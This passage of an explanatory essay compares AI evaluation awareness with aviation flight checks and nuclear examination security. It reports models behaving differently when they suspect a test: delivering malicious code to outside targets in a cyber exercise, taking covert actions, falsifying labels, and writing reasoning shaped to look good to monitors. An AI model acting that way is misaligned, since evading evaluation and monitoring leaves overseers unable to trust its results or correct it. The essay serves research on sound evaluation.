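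In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI tried to keep using its results by excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Among the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, but unstated awareness still could.

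Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the same problem at UK AISI, as they report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They gave models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognizing the test.

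In separate experiments that reconstructed a real incident, the same team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results because it was too often aware of the simulation. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior just because a model says it is in a simulation, since models have said the same about real targets. Bad behavior in a recognized test is still important evidence, even though good behavior is weak evidence. Similarly, in the earlier invented example of a known flight check, a failure revealed much more than a pass.

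This response has a weakness, because evaluators mostly count the cases where models say they recognize a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that recognition is becoming less visible. It suggests that Anthropic contributed to this by accidentally rewarding or penalizing the content of Claude Mythos's and Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning during training, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, a falling rate of stated awareness could be a bad sign. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of awareness in its report on Mythos 5.

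### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Each pairing with aviation or nuclear power is useful up to a point.

| AI response | Closest counterpart | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic tests | An LOE flown as a complete trip | The crew still knows it is in a simulator |
| Rebuilt conversations | Scenarios based on pilots' own reports | The model continues an actual conversation, while the crew flies a re-creation |
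| Suppressing the signal | Telling pilots that the stall exercises are over | Researchers change the model itself, not what it is told |
| Unpublished tests | Examination security in nuclear plants | A model can recognize a secret test by its format |
| Monitoring real use | LOSA and flight recorders | A monitor can cover every session and sometimes stop the work |
| Reporting recognition | Checking crews' scores for signs of a leak | Evaluators look for recognition mainly in the model's reasoning |

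The most basic difference is that pilots always know they are in a simulator. An examiner can hide which failure is coming, or even suggest that none is, but cannot make the crew believe they are carrying passengers. Hiding the scenario is enough to make a flight check more informative, but AI evaluators may also have to hide from the model that it is being tested.

A model may also suspect a test during real use, whereas no pilot mistakes a real flight for a simulator session. Ivanov, who designed a set of tests called LURE to be indistinguishable from production data, considers this suspicion an acceptable by-product. If a model is equally suspicious in tests and real use, its suspicion will not make the tests misleading.

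Even an accurate test does not make the model safe. In Anthropic's replays of its security incidents, at least one model acted very differently depending on whether it described the target as real or simulated in its reasoning. A model that is careless whenever it suspects a simulation would be dangerous if it often suspected one in deployment.

The second difference is what a misleading pass conceals. A pilot who has rehearsed one engine failure may not know how to handle another, and the usual remedy is more practice. A model may know what it should do but do something else when it thinks the situation is real, and more tests of its knowledge would not reveal this. The rehearsed pilot is more like a model that has learned the answers to a published benchmark, whose score also overstates its ability.

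In some ways, AI evaluators have an easier job than flight examiners. An unannounced stall can surprise a pilot only once, but researchers can repeat a test on a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of the previous run. Apollo ran that scenario 10,000 times, enough to estimate the rate of falsified labels at between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 percent.

Repeating a test makes the result more precise but does not remove the effect of recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it treats the situation as real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of the tests, 10,000 test runs will produce about ten failures. The evaluator would measure a failure rate of about 0.1 percent, one-tenth of the rate when the model treats the situation as real.

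Researchers can also read part of a model's internal activity, weaken a signal in it and observe the effect, or replay a decision with one sentence changed. A flight examiner has to infer what a pilot was thinking from actions, eye movements and the debriefing. The researchers' access partly makes up for the model's ability to recognize tests, and would do so more fully if the readings could reliably show when that recognition had affected an individual result.

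When developers use test results to improve a model, the training can teach it to recognize the test as well as to behave better. Pilots also train for their checks, but the worst usual outcome is a narrow skill. Hobbhahn reports that some of the alignment training Apollo studied with OpenAI at least doubled evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's o3 model, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 percent, while stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent.

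Stated awareness of 4.5 percent is too low to explain such a large fall by itself, so the training may well have improved the model. But unstated awareness could also have contributed, and the test scores cannot show how much. Building new tests after training and comparing forecasts with real use after release both reduce this problem.

A crew on its best behavior during a line check is therefore a closer human parallel than a pilot who has rehearsed a simulator exercise. The crew already has the necessary skills but may not take the same care on other flights.

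AI evaluators cannot easily copy LOSA's promise of no discipline, because a model has no license to protect and its habits come from earlier training. A promise may still have some effect, since Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic told it that its answer would stay private. But a model can learn from published research that evaluators make such promises.

A better approach is to check test results against real use, as an airline could check its LOSA results against flight recorders. OpenAI already does this when it forecasts a model's misbehavior before release and then measures it in real conversations. This comparison can show that a test was misleading even if nobody can tell whether the model recognized the test, as long as monitoring can still detect the misbehavior.
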